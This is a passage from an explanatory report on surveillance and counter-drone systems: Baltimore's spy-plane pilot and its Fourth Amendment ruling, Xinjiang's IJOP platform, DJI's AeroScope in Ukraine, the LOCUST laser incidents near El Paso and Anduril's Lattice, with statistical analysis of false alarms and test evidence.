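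### Did the planes help solve crimes?

infonews.ca's *Baltimore Police releases report on aerial surveillance test* gives early figures that the police published in September 2020. Police had made arrests in 17 of the 81 cases with aerial evidence (21%) and in 113 of the 697 cases without it (16%). At the lower rate, the 81 cases would have led to about 13 arrests, a difference of about four, which could easily be chance. The comparison also includes crimes where police caught someone at the scene and did not need aerial evidence.

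*Preliminary Findings from the Aerial Investigation Research Pilot* (RAND, 2021) dealt with the second problem by including only crimes that police had not solved within a day. It compared cases that had aerial evidence with similar cases that did not. Police solved the cases with aerial evidence at a rate seven percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference. RAND estimated that the programme may have helped solve 11 additional serious crimes in six months. At the pilot's full price, that would be about $335,000 per additional crime solved.

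RAND found that Baltimore's surveillance planes provided evidence on only 10% of the crimes they were supposed to help with. The program might have done better with three working planes. The Baltimore Police Department's *Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Pilot Program Mid Term Review* (2020) shows that weather and mechanical problems cut flying hours in at least four weeks. The city's decision not to fly at night was a bigger limit.

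The seven-point difference has weaknesses too. Cases were not randomly assigned to the planes, and a shooting in daylight may have more witnesses than one at midnight. RAND also pointed out that criminals might shift to operating at night, and that detectives might spend less or more time on cases without aerial evidence. It planned a citywide analysis for April 2022 and declined to judge the programme's overall effectiveness before then. Arnold Ventures paid for both the pilot and RAND's evaluation, but the modest result gives little reason to think RAND was trying to please its funder.

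Using the cameras in Iraq and Afghanistan gave decent evidence that they could follow a vehicle across a city. But it couldn't show how many of Baltimore's shootings would happen in daylight with a plane overhead, or how many of those the police would have solved anyway.

### Following the wrong dot

A surveillance programme can help police solve more crimes and still lead detectives to innocent people. The Policing Project reports that analysts sometimes lost the person or car they were tracking because of cloud or traffic, but apparently nobody measured how often they followed the wrong one without noticing.

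Losing a track wastes time, but switching to the wrong one is worse. This can happen when a car goes under a bridge, two similar cars come out, and the analyst follows the wrong one. The risk grows with the length of the track, as the risk of a false match grows with the size of a face gallery. In a hypothetical track with 50 such moments and an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each, the chance of making no mistakes is only 61%. A system that is very accurate over two streets could therefore be unreliable over 20.

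Analysts can catch many of these mistakes by checking ground cameras. If plate readers record the same number at both ends of a journey, the analyst has probably followed the right car. One tracked subject passed more than 70 of the city's street cameras. Pedestrians have no number plates, so their tracks are harder to confirm. The city could have measured the error rate fairly cheaply by having analysts track volunteers who walked and drove around with GPS devices, without showing the analysts the GPS data.

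The missing figure matters because analysts also labelled the people they followed. Someone directly involved in a crime was "primary", and someone who had met that person was an "associate". If a track switched from one person's dot to another's, a stranger could get either label. The stranger would still have some protection, because a track was only a lead and detectives needed other evidence to get a conviction. But detectives might well have visited or questioned the stranger first.

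### Why the safeguards did not satisfy the court

The community organisation Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle and two Baltimore residents sued before the pilot programme's first flight. They argued that the programme violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant. Judge Bennett refused to block the flights. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2020), a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld his decision by two votes to one.

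All 15 judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit then reheard the case and reversed the result by eight votes to seven. Chief Judge Gregory's majority opinion in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) relies on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to obtain records of where a person's phone has been, because such records reveal the whole pattern of someone's life.

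The city's best-known safeguard was that each person would appear as a single anonymous dot. The majority thought this protected people very little, because movements can reveal identity. Many people leave from and return to the same home, and police can look up who lives there. Gregory cited a study of about 1.5 million phone users in which four randomly chosen location points were enough to single out 95% of them. A unique pattern of movement doesn't include a name, but police also had street cameras and plate readers to help them find it.

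The city also argued that the planes could not follow anyone for long because they didn't fly at night. Gregory answered that people mostly move around during the day. If someone went home in the evening, analysts could pick up the trail from the same house in the morning. The phone records in *Carpenter* also had gaps, and often placed the phone only within an area of up to four square miles.

Restricting searches to serious crimes did not make the program constitutional either, because it limited only what analysts looked at, and the planes still had to record everyone. Once a crime occurred, police could go back through at least 45 days of images, so whoever became a suspect had in effect been under surveillance for six weeks. The majority compared this to the general warrants of the colonial era, which let British officers search homes without suspecting anybody in particular. It held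 that looking at the data was a search and was unconstitutional without a warrant.

This reasoning might still hold if the tracking were perfectly accurate. Better validation evidence could help a stranger whom an analyst has confused with a suspect, but more accurate tracking would make the record of everyone's movements more revealing.

### The dissent

Judge Wilkinson, who had written the panel's decision, disagreed with nearly every step. The programme had already ended, so he saw nothing left to block. The majority had also rejected a trial judge's findings based on fewer than 100 pages of evidence, before anyone had established how the system worked in practice.

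On privacy, Wilkinson argued that the Supreme Court had long allowed much more detailed aerial photography, including pictures of a private garden taken from 1,000 feet. Judges in earlier cases had objected to long-term tracking, but the trial judge found that the planes could follow someone for 12 hours at most. Phone records were also cheap and easy to obtain, while aerial tracking took hours of work. The Court had also accepted other programmes that affect many innocent people, such as random roadside checks for drunk drivers, when the danger was serious enough.

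Wilkinson pointed out that 335 people were murdered in Baltimore in 2020, and criticised the majority for not mentioning it. He argued that an elected government should be free to try the planes, even if they were not the best answer. He did not object to the city ending the programme, but had "a big problem" with judges doing so. Gregory replied in a separate opinion that Baltimore already spent more per person on policing than almost any comparable city, and that many residents did not see more surveillance as the cure for violence. *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support for City's Aerial Investigation* (2020) reported that a University of Baltimore survey of almost 850 residents found some support for the planes.

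The Policing Project's audit supports Wilkinson's complaint that the judges had too little evidence, but it also shows that he was wrong about the 12-hour limit. The auditors had warned the city's lawyers before the panel hearing that their account was inaccurate. The lawyers filed a correction, but it still implied that all tracking was connected to people or vehicles at a crime scene. The full court's majority mentioned the audit but said it had not relied on it.

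The labour needed for tracking also does not seem to have protected anybody. Bennett's opinion accepted that an analyst needed about one hour to follow two hours of a vehicle's movements. The company later told the auditors that following a person took at least two hours for each hour of images. Even at the slower rate, analysts met every request from the police. Software that followed the dots automatically would remove that labour.

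### The platform in Xinjiang

Auditors in Baltimore could read the contract and interview the staff, but Human Rights Watch had to reverse-engineer a phone app to learn how Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) works. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) describes IJOP as one of the main tools of mass surveillance in a region with 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Credible estimates at the time put the number of people in "political education" camps at up to one million.

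Purchasing notices show that the platform's supplier is a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned military contractor. In March 2016, CETC announced a government contract to predict terrorism by gathering data on citizens' everyday behaviour and flagging unusual activity. Another company, then wholly owned by CETC, wrote the app that police and other officials use to communicate with the central system.

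Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to disassemble it. Cure53's engineers used the code to recreate many of the screens that officials see. To check who had made the app, researchers compared its digital certificate with that of another app from the presumed developer, and the two matched. A person who knew the real app also recognised the screenshots.

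Human Rights Watch had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so it could see the app's instructions to officials on what to collect and investigate, but not the data on real people or the calculations in the central system. CETC had not answered its questions by publication.

The screens show that officials use the app to collect personal details, report suspicious circumstances and carry out investigations the platform assigns. The details include people's height to the centimetre and the colour of their car. The platform can flag someone for using an unusual amount of electricity, carrying a phone registered to someone else, or leaving their home area without permission. The app also treats 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, along with habits such as "often avoiding using the front door". Officers are told to investigate people whose relatives have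 a new phone number or foreign links.

Some flags have more to do with violence, such as those for families of people who blew themselves up. But Human Rights Watch found that many or most of the flagged behaviours have no clear connection to terrorism, and it doubts that stopping terrorism is a central goal of the system. The authorities use the same information at checkpoints to restrict movement. Depending on how much of a threat they think a person is, they may stop that person from leaving the country, their home district or their house.

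According to Human Rights Watch, the Chinese authorities justify the surveillance as a way to fight terrorism and say their "sophisticated" systems keep Xinjiang safe by targeting terrorists "with precision". Human Rights Watch calls these claims wildly inaccurate and believes many of the practices break both Chinese and international law.

### When nobody counts false positives

In statistics, precision means the share of alarms that are correct, so the government could test its claim. High precision is hard to achieve when targets are rare. In the worked example's police case, where 1 person in 10,000 was armed, fewer than one alarm in a hundred was correct. If the same share of the 13 million people were planning attacks, that detector, with its 1% false-alarm rate, would wrongly flag about 130,000 people.

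Even a 1% false-positive rate is optimistic for a system with so many grounds for suspicion. If 20 independent criteria each applied to 2% of harmless people, together they would flag about a third of harmless people. The real figure would be lower because the criteria overlap. Someone with relatives abroad, for example, is more likely to use WhatsApp. Officials could also require a person to meet several criteria before acting. But each added criterion flags more harmless people unless officials also require more matches.

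Many of these flags would be accurate in the narrow sense that the person really did use more electricity than usual. Better sensors can't correct the mistake of treating that as a sign of danger.

An organisation would normally discover the problem by checking what became of the people it flagged, but detention makes this very difficult. If a detained man never attacks anybody, the authorities can say that they prevented an attack or, if they have released him, that the camp reformed him. A useless system could produce the same results, because no outcome would count as a false positive. If engineers then used the detentions as examples of correctly identified threats, the software would learn to repeat the officials' decisions and would appear to grow more accurate.

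One mistake can also lead to others, because the platform treats some relationships as suspicious. A wrongly flagged person may draw attention to relatives, who then have more contact with the police and more entries in their files.

The platform generates lists of people, and human officials evaluate them for detention. But official documents state that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", which Human Rights Watch reads as a push to detain as many "untrustworthy" people as possible. This implicitly treats missing one dangerous person as far worse than locking up many harmless ones, so the threshold for detention is close to zero. The app also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, so an official who wants to clear somebody may have little reason to spend extra time on the case.

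### Who could stop each programme

| | Baltimore | Xinjiang |
|---|---|---|
| Independent courts | Judges considered a challenge before the pilot's first flight and ruled against the programme 14 months later | No independent judiciary; detainees have no right to a lawyer |
| Measured errors | RAND estimated the effect on solved crimes; apparently nobody measured wrong tracks | No known count of people flagged by mistake |
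| Power to stop it | City officials, under pressure from voters, and the courts | The government that runs it |

Baltimore's surveillance flights stopped because the pilot programme ended on schedule in October 2020, not because of a court ruling. A new mayor who opposed the programme took office in December, and the Board of Estimates cancelled the contract in February 2021, four months before the final ruling. By then the city had deleted all but 14.2% of the images, keeping those it thought it needed for about 200 criminal cases. When the judges asked whether the flights could resume, the city's lawyer answered, "Not under this Mayor." The ruling made it much harder for a later mayor to bring back the same programme without warrants.

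Baltimore had the same courts and elections during the 2016 trial, but they protected nobody because residents could not challenge flights they did not know about. Journalists, rather than any procedure for approving the system, made the flights public. Even in 2020, an independent auditor who was supposed to check the company's compliance started two months late because nobody had secured the funding.

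In Xinjiang, publicity did not give residents a way to stop the programme. Human Rights Watch first described the platform in February 2018 and called in 2019 for the government to shut it down and delete the data. It also asked other countries to use sanctions and export controls. The United States had already restricted exports to CETC and the app's developer in August 2018, citing a risk to its own national security. Such restrictions can make it harder for a supplier to get foreign technology, but they don't let anyone in Xinjiang see or contest a flag.

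## Drone detection and counter-drone weapons in Ukraine and El Paso

AeroScope, a system that airports and police used to find drone pilots, moved from civilian use to combat in 2022, when it became part of the war in Ukraine. In 2026, US border officers near El Paso, Texas, fired LOCUST, an Army laser, at what they took for a drug cartel's drone, bringing a military weapon into border policing.

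### What AeroScope showed

DJI, a company in Shenzhen, China, made AeroScope. Bender (2022), in *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted*, puts DJI's share of the market for off-the-shelf drones at 70–80%. The company's drones sent out a radio message called DroneID, which AeroScope receivers picked up and displayed. According to DroneXL's *DJI accused of limiting use of Aeroscope for Ukrainian military*, the message included the drone's location, heading, altitude, speed and serial number, and the pilot's location. The receiver also recorded a code for the owner's DJI account, and police could ask DJI for the name on that account.

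DJI launched AeroScope in 2017 as an "electronic license plate", according to the drone news site DRONELIFE. Unlike a license plate, it also showed where the pilot was, which was its most useful feature because a drone's pilot may be out of sight a mile away. If somebody flew near a runway, airport staff could use that location to find the pilot and get the drone down. DJI marketed the system for airports, prisons and nuclear power plants.

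DJI had told journalists at The Verge that the signal was encrypted. According to DroneXL (2022), security researcher Kevin Finisterre showed on 31 March 2022 that it was not, and DJI's spokesman, Adam Lisberg, then admitted he had been misinformed. Bender found that the signal was also unencrypted in both transmission systems used by DJI's newer drones. DJI kept one of the formats secret, but reading the messages did not require a key. Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI* (2023) describes a German team that reached the same conclusion. The team also found 16 security flaws, some of which let a user change a drone's serial number. DJI has fixed the flaws.

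AeroScope therefore worked best on people with no reason to tamper with their drones. In civilian life, most pilots who cause trouble probably fit that description. During the 2026 World Cup, US authorities seized about 700 drones and arrested 12 people, according to DroneXL (2026). Officers spoke to nearly every pilot because they had no other way to learn what the pilot had intended. Knowing where a pilot is standing lets officers go and talk to them.

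### Ukraine's complaint and DJI's reply

In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, published a letter to DJI, which DroneXL (2022) reprinted with the company's answer. Fedorov wrote that the Russian army was using an extended version of AeroScope brought from Syria, and was using DJI products to guide missiles that killed civilians. He offered to provide evidence but included none in the letter. *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia* (Gordon, 2022) reports a more specific allegation by Fedorov, that Russian forces located Ukrainian drone operators with AeroScope and attacked them. DJI told a Chinese news site that the allegation was "complete nonsense".

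Fedorov asked DJI to switch on AeroScope for Ukrainian users, to supply a map of every DJI product working in Ukraine, and to block drones bought in Russia, Syria or Lebanon. DJI answered that it did not hold users' locations, had not changed AeroScope in Ukraine and could not turn the broadcast off. It offered to set up geofencing, which stops drones from flying in a chosen area, but this would apply to everyone's DJI drones, and only if their owners had updated the software. Ukrainian pilots were using DJI drones to follow Russian convoys, so geofencing would have limited Ukraine's own surveillance as well.

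C4ISRNet reports that DJI's statement that the broadcast "cannot be turned off" was false. It says researchers had shown this in 2018 and programmers released software in May 2022 to hide pilots from AeroScope. Ukraine also accused DJI of disabling Ukrainian receivers. Infotel's *Dji and the war in Ukraine* calls the evidence inconclusive and says DJI blamed power or internet outages.

If Fedorov was right about the attacks, AeroScope caused harm by correctly locating drone pilots, whereas all the harm in the worked example of one detector in three missions came from false alarms and misses. At an airport, a correct location leads police to the pilot, which makes bystanders safer, but in a war it can draw artillery fire. A feature that protected bystanders in peacetime therefore endangered pilots in combat, and any improvement in its accuracy would have increased that danger.

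The peacetime privacy safeguard also became irrelevant. It kept police from turning an account code into a name without DJI's help, but an attacker needs only the location.

Real encryption would have shut out people who built their own receivers, but DJI had supplied AeroScope receivers to both countries, and anyone who had a receiver with the key could still have used it. An off switch would hide soldiers, but it would also hide people flying drugs into prisons.

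On 26 April 2022, DJI (2022) announced that it would suspend all business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed its compliance rules. Lisberg told Fortune that DJI wanted to help ensure nobody used its drones in combat. Lisberg said that DJI had "never anticipated" wartime uses of AeroScope. The suspension could do little about drones and receivers already in the two countries.

Unmanned Airspace's *DJI stops sales of its AeroScope drone detection system* reports that DJI stopped making the portable receiver in August 2022 and later ended AeroScope altogether. DroneXL (2023) gives two likely reasons, neither of them the war: US security agencies kept criticizing a feature that DJI had designed partly to help them, and the United States was about to require a similar broadcast, Remote ID, from most drones by September 2023. The Remote ID requirement is sensible for civilian airspace. DJI's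 reply to Fedorov cited it as another reason not to use such drones in war.

### What LOCUST automates

AeroVironment, a US company, makes LOCUST, a laser that disables a drone by holding a beam on it. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration launches US counter-drone safety strategy* describes it as a system to detect, track and disable drones up to medium size. A person decides whether to fire, but an automatic safety system can prevent the laser from firing. Published accounts of the two mistakes in Texas don't attribute either one to AI or explain whether software or a person first mistook a balloon for a drone.

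In October 2024 Jason Mayes, a test official at US Northern Command, said that the biggest concern about using lasers at home was "the impact of the laser when it moves beyond its target". He wondered how far the beam would travel and whether it could affect passing aircraft, satellites or "hikers up on a hill" (Altman, 2026, *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example Of Drone Defense Policy Struggles*). Mayes thought approval for domestic use was possible once the military had dealt with such questions.

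### The balloon and the closed airport

By early 2026 the FAA was assessing the laser's risk to other aircraft. Altman cites a New York Times report that FAA officials had warned the Pentagon they would have to close nearby airspace if they did not get enough time and information to finish the assessment. The law required the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate with the FAA before introducing new counter-drone technology. According to DroneXL (2026), the agencies had argued for months over whether coordinating meant getting permission or just giving notice. Crellin (2026) reports in *El Paso flights resume after anti-drone laser testing* that they planned to discuss the laser's safety on 20 February.

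Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth agreed to let CBP use the Army's laser, according to an official quoted in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026). The official said CBP fired it before the meeting, without telling the FAA, near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso's airport. Altman explains that CBP was involved largely because federal law limits where and when the military can shoot down drones inside the country. The target was supposed to be a cartel's drone, but a US official told NPR that it now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon, in a report Michigan Public ran as *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026).

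Late on 10 February, the FAA ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace within ten miles of El Paso's airport, up to about 18,000 feet. The order grounded even police and medical flights, and medical evacuation flights diverted to Las Cruces, New Mexico, about 45 miles away. A Fort Bliss spokesman told TWZ that the base was as surprised as anyone (*Claims Swirl Around Government’s Response To Cartel Drone Threat*, 2026). The closure lasted about eight hours. According to DroneXL, the White House ended it after the subject came up in a meeting in the chief of staff's office.

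Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, announced that the FAA and the military had responded to a "cartel drone incursion". Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, replied that this was not what Congress had heard. The FAA may have been worried about more than the laser. CNN reported, in a story carried by KION, that US military drones watching the cartels had also raised concerns about civilian traffic.

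### The second firing

About two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles to the southeast, shot down a CBP drone with the laser. Shepardson (2026), in *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico*, dates this to 25 February, and DroneXL to the 26th. CBP had launched the drone without notifying the military task force on the border, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). Like the Patriot crews who shot down allied aircraft in 2003, the soldiers lacked information about who else was in the sky.

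In a joint statement, the agencies called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was flying in military airspace, far from commercial flights. The FAA closed more airspace, but Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the closure did not affect commercial flights. Three senior House Democrats said the administration had sidestepped a bill to train operators and improve communication between the agencies. Senator Tammy Duckworth called for independent investigations.

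Accounts of the two firings disagree on several points.

| | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| When CBP fired | 10 February (DroneXL) | Days before the closure (ABC News) |
| What CBP hit | A party balloon (Michigan Public) | Nothing (Associated Press) |
| Whether cartel drones were involved | Yes, according to the administration | CBP hit a balloon; at least one cartel drone was also disabled, at an unclear date (CBS, quoted by TWZ) |
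| The CBP drone | Cost about $30 million (DroneXL, citing congressional aides) | Small (Altman's outlet, in a later headline) |

The Associated Press may have meant only that CBP did not hit a real drone, which would fit with the balloon. The $30 million figure looks doubtful because that is the price of a large surveillance aircraft, and LOCUST's makers designed it for smaller ones.

### Airliners, eyesight and balloons

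A laser crew on a battlefield worries mainly about drones that get through, but near El Paso the crew also had to consider what was behind the target. ABC News quotes drone expert Molly Campbell on the risks of blinded pilots and scrambled electronics. Falling debris is another danger. Even laser pointers are a nuisance to aviation, and pilots reported 10,993 laser incidents in 2025, according to FOD News' *FAA Greenlights Anti-Drone Laser Weapons Near Commercial Flight Paths Along US Border*.

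The decision rule from the worked example needs an extra term to cover this. Let $p$ be the probability that the target is a hostile drone, $q$ the probability that the beam reaches an aircraft or a bystander, and $H$ the harm if it does. As before, $C_{FN}$ is the cost of letting a hostile drone go and $C_{FP}$ the cost of destroying something harmless. Firing is the better choice only if

$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP} + qH.$$

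Even when a crew is certain of its target ($p=1$), $C_{FN}$ must be larger than $qH$ to justify firing. If hitting an airliner would be a million times worse than letting a drug smuggler's drone escape, $q$ has to be below one in a million, and better identification can't help meet that limit.

In combat, $C_{FN}$ is high because the drone may be carrying explosives, and $q$ is usually low because airliners stay away. At the border, cartels mostly use drones to carry drugs and watch officers, so a miss usually does less harm, although some cartels have armed drones. Destroying a balloon does almost no harm in itself, but it means accepting the risk $qH$ for no benefit.

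It isn't obvious how high $p$ normally is at the border. A Homeland Security official told Congress that sensors detected about 148 drones a day within 500 metres of the border, or roughly 4,500 a month. Military officials have spoken of more than 1,000 incursions a month. The two figures may count different things, but if they are comparable, many of the detected drones never cross. Government drones and balloons also fly in the area.

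No single agency knew everything it needed. The FAA understood civilian air traffic and what would endanger it, but lacked test data on the laser. DroneXL says the FAA had been requesting that data for months. The Army and AeroVironment were best placed to supply it. At Fort Hancock, CBP had the missing information, that the drone was its own.

The FAA could not stop the laser, so it kept aircraft out of the way. This brought $q$ close to zero for airliners, but it delayed patients. Planning the closure, limiting it to a smaller area and warning hospitals would have given much of the same protection. The Associated Press points to an earlier failure between the same organisations. Investigators of the 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people, found that the FAA and the Army had not shared data on close calls.

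### The White Sands tests

On 7 and 8 March, officials from several agencies, including the FAA, tested the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. DefenseScoop describes two of the main tests. In one, testers fired at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767 for several seconds, at the laser's maximum effective range, to see what damage it would do. In the other, they flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that the safety system would detect the aircraft's signals and block the laser.

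An unplanned test may have been more persuasive. The laser shut itself down, and the puzzled testers later found that it had detected an airliner approaching an Albuquerque airport miles away. For an airport city this is the right kind of mistake, because holding fire unnecessarily does little harm. But the same caution could make the weapon hard to use beside a busy runway, and soldiers under attack might want a less cautious setting.

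Defence officials reported that the fuselage test showed no damage to civilian aircraft. An aircraft closer than the maximum effective range would probably receive a more intense beam. Testing a fuselage also can't measure the light's effect on a pilot's eyes. The testers carried out other evaluations, but the published descriptions do not mention one that covered this.

These tests mostly concerned $q$ and $H$, whereas the mistakes in February concerned $p$. Colonel Scott McLellan, deputy director of the military's counter-drone task force, did say that the tests included friendly and unknown aircraft, and that the system blocked the operator in many scenarios. But a system that detects aircraft by their signals won't detect a balloon, and it may not detect a government drone that isn't transmitting. DroneXL similarly blames the February incidents on agencies not telling each other what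 was flying.

On 10 April the FAA (2026) and the Pentagon announced a safety agreement. They concluded that the laser does not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft", which allows for some risk. In the same statement, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, made the stronger claim that such systems do not present "an increased risk to the flying public". An FAA official told The New York Times that the risk to aircraft would be minimal even if the beam hit one directly. The FAA planned to warn pilots about laser activity near the border.

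The military task force declined to give DefenseScoop the agreement, so outsiders can't check what distances, angles or conditions it covers. Senator Maria Cantwell asked both agencies for a briefing on how they reached it.

### Wider use since April

In July the Justice and Homeland Security departments issued an interim rule for domestic counter-drone work. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the rule's subjects include training, authorised technologies, airspace approval and air traffic control. The rule matters beyond the border because Congress had recently allowed trained state and local police to take down drones.

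Stone (2026) reports in *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* that the military was using the laser again by late August, when it shot down three cartel drones in Texas's Rio Grande Valley. Military officials told CBS News (2026) that the laser had taken down 11 drones in less than two weeks, while drone activity fell by 75%. Two weeks is a short time, though, and smugglers may have paused or moved elsewhere. Eleven hits are also too few to show that mistakes are now rare. Even if every target was hostile, an error rate of 24% would still produce 11 correct shots in a row about one time in 20.

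The laser's setting has continued to change. *Laser Weapons Will Be Deployed At Cape Canaveral Spaceport To Take Down Drones* (Altman, 2026) reports a planned deployment at the Florida launch site. *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Pentagon chose the four in October to field and test. Fort Bliss is one of five sites for a year-long trial. By November, LOCUST was also guarding President Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate, a few miles from Palm Beach's airport. DroneXL had cautioned in April that clearance for the southern border did not automatically extend to Washington, where the airspace is more complicated, and the same caution seems to apply in Palm Beach.

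On 9 November the administration announced an agreement between five departments, including Transportation, Defense and Homeland Security, on how to assess, test and deploy counter-drone systems. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Coordinate Counter-Drone Testing and Deployment* reports that the FAA will assess whether a technology could disrupt aircraft or navigation equipment. The Jerusalem Post reports that the plan includes temporary flight restrictions along the southern border, so airspace closures may become a routine precaution instead of an emergency measure.

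If the departments follow this process, the FAA should get its test data before anyone fires, which it did not in February. It is less clear whether the departments must tell each other where their own drones are flying. A shared display such as Lattice's could show the soldiers a CBP drone, but only if CBP added its flights to the display.

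## Anduril's Lattice, from border towers to army fire control

In March 2026, the US military's counter-drone task force chose Lattice to connect its sensors and weapons in an $87 million order, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order* (2026). Eight years earlier, CBP had started using the same software to look for people crossing the Mexican border near San Diego.

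### Four missions in eight years

CBP began with four towers in early 2018. FedScoop's *CBP more than doubling autonomous sentry towers along Southwest border* describes a 30-foot, solar-powered tower with sensors near the top and a computer that picks out objects of interest from visual, radar and thermal data. By 2020 CBP had 60 of these towers and planned to add 140. Matt Steckman, then Anduril's chief revenue officer, said Lattice tracked objects and activity but did not identify individuals.

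A tower turns on its radio only if the software finds something relevant. This saves agents from watching hours of empty desert, but it also means they receive no picture of anything the software doesn't flag. They learn that it missed someone only if they find that person another way.

By 2020 Anduril was also adapting Lattice to protect military bases in the Middle East, where militias reportedly used drones to choose targets for rockets. Steckman said the company was using the same software with better sensors. Britain's Ministry of Defence later paid for a similar demonstration, worth £3.8 million over two years according to Scott's *UK Strategic Command explores AI-based force protection under Project TALOS*. That version of Lattice alerts operators to intruders and drones and also offers options for dealing with them, including attack.

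The third mission was missile defence. Defense News reports that Anduril spent 11 months adapting its border and base technology to detect cruise missiles, then set up three towers at White Sands Missile Range for an Air Force demonstration in 2020. A network of border towers was a sensible place to start because cruise missiles fly low and follow the ground, so defenders need many small radars spread over a wide area.

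Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, said the towers correctly classified all the stand-in missiles but did not say how many there were. An operator only had to confirm that the software was tracking the right thing and send a command to a weapon. Brose said the demonstration ran "without a human in the loop", presumably referring to detection and tracking. He acknowledged the technology still needed a lot of testing.

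By 2023 Anduril was offering its own weapon to go with the software, an interceptor drone with a warhead (Demarest, *Anduril unveils Anvil-M counter-drone kit that can defeat smaller UAS*, 2023). In October 2025, Anduril won an Army competition for counter-drone fire control, the software that directs weapons at a target. In November, the company announced that Lattice would serve the Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver programme. Anduril says one operator will be able to manage several threats at once (DefenseScoop, *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program*, 2025).

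| | Border towers | Base protection | Cruise-missile demonstration | Army fire control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software's output | An alert about a person or vehicle | An alert and a list of responses | A classified track to confirm | A track that can direct a weapon |
| Who acts | A Border Patrol agent | Base security staff | An operator | An operator handling several threats |
| Likely time to act | Minutes | Minutes for a walker, about a minute for a drone | Seconds | Seconds |
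| Harm from a false alarm | A wasted trip or a needless stop | A confrontation, or a harmless drone destroyed | A weapon fired at a harmless aircraft | A friendly drone or aircraft shot down |
| Harm from a miss | Someone crosses unnoticed | An attack on the base | A missile strike | A drone strike on troops |

The times depend mostly on how fast the targets move. Someone walking at 5 km/h takes 24 minutes to cover two kilometres. A drone at 100 km/h takes 72 seconds, and a cruise missile at 900 km/h takes eight seconds. In 24 minutes an agent can study the picture, call a colleague and drive over to check.

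An agent who responds to an alert and finds a cow loses some time but corrects the error. CBP could measure the towers' false-alarm rate by recording what agents find. But EFF points out that the towers also overlook towns, school playgrounds and backyards, so a wrong label may send an armed agent after someone who lives there.

A track has to be much more precise to direct a weapon than to guide a border agent. An agent can still find a person on foot if the reported position is off by 30 metres, but the same error may cause an interceptor to miss a drone. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in just over one second, so a delay that long is enough to cause the error.

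Both kinds of mistake are deadlier in combat, so the border setting doesn't show whether the army should use a higher or lower threshold. That depends partly on how many friendly aircraft are overhead, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed.

### What the tower audits measured

The best public evidence on the border mission is GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), which finds that CBP's existing towers met all three of their main requirements, for detection, availability and data transmission. The results combine towers from several makers. GAO doesn't give a false-alarm rate or say how many people the towers missed.

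Reports of arrests leave the same gap. 404 Media's *CBP Is Testing Palmer Luckey's AI-Powered Surveillance Towers in the Great Lakes* cites a WIRED report that Anduril's system helped officials catch 55 people in ten weeks. To judge the software, one would also need to know how many people it missed and how many alerts led agents to nothing.

CBP plans to expand from about 800 towers (GAO gives both 803 and 830) to 2,300 by 2034. Nearly 1,500 of the new ones will be long-range autonomous towers for coasts and waterways, which are quite unlike the desert. GAO, whose information mostly dates from September 2025, reports that CBP had not begun testing future deployments. According to FedScoop, CBP's commissioner told Congress in 2026 that four vendors had passed an "autonomy test" and that a second round would follow soon.

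Oversight of the programme has been weak. The programme has run since 2022 without an approved baseline, the document that sets its cost, schedule and performance goals. In October 2025 DHS dissolved the office that supervised the department's largest purchases, then restored at least part of it in May 2026.

Defense One (2026) reports that DHS has not hired enough people to keep up with its growing number of cameras and sensors. The shortage is a good reason to want automatic alerts, but it also leaves fewer people to notice when the alerts are wrong.

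### Four intercepts at Yuma

Before the Army announcement, Lattice went through a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Anduril says the platform integrated a previously undisclosed sensor and weapon within hours and achieved "four out of four kills" in live fire. The Army's notice of the competition result, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025), quotes an officer who called the evaluation rigorous and realistic, but it includes no test data.

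Let $s$ be the true probability that the system stops a drone under the conditions of the trial. If the shots are independent, the probability of four successes in a row is $s^4$. The lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval is the value of $s$ at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

$$s^4 = 0.025, \quad\text{so}\quad s = 0.025^{1/4} \approx 0.40.$$

The interval therefore runs from 40% to 100%. Raising the lower end to 90% would take 36 successes without a failure, and raising it to 99% would take 368.

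These differences matter a great deal when several drones attack together. The table covers a hypothetical attack by ten drones in which the defenders get one independent shot at each.

| True success rate per shot | Chance of four out of four | Chance of stopping all ten drones |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.6% | 0.01% |
| 70% | 24% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% |
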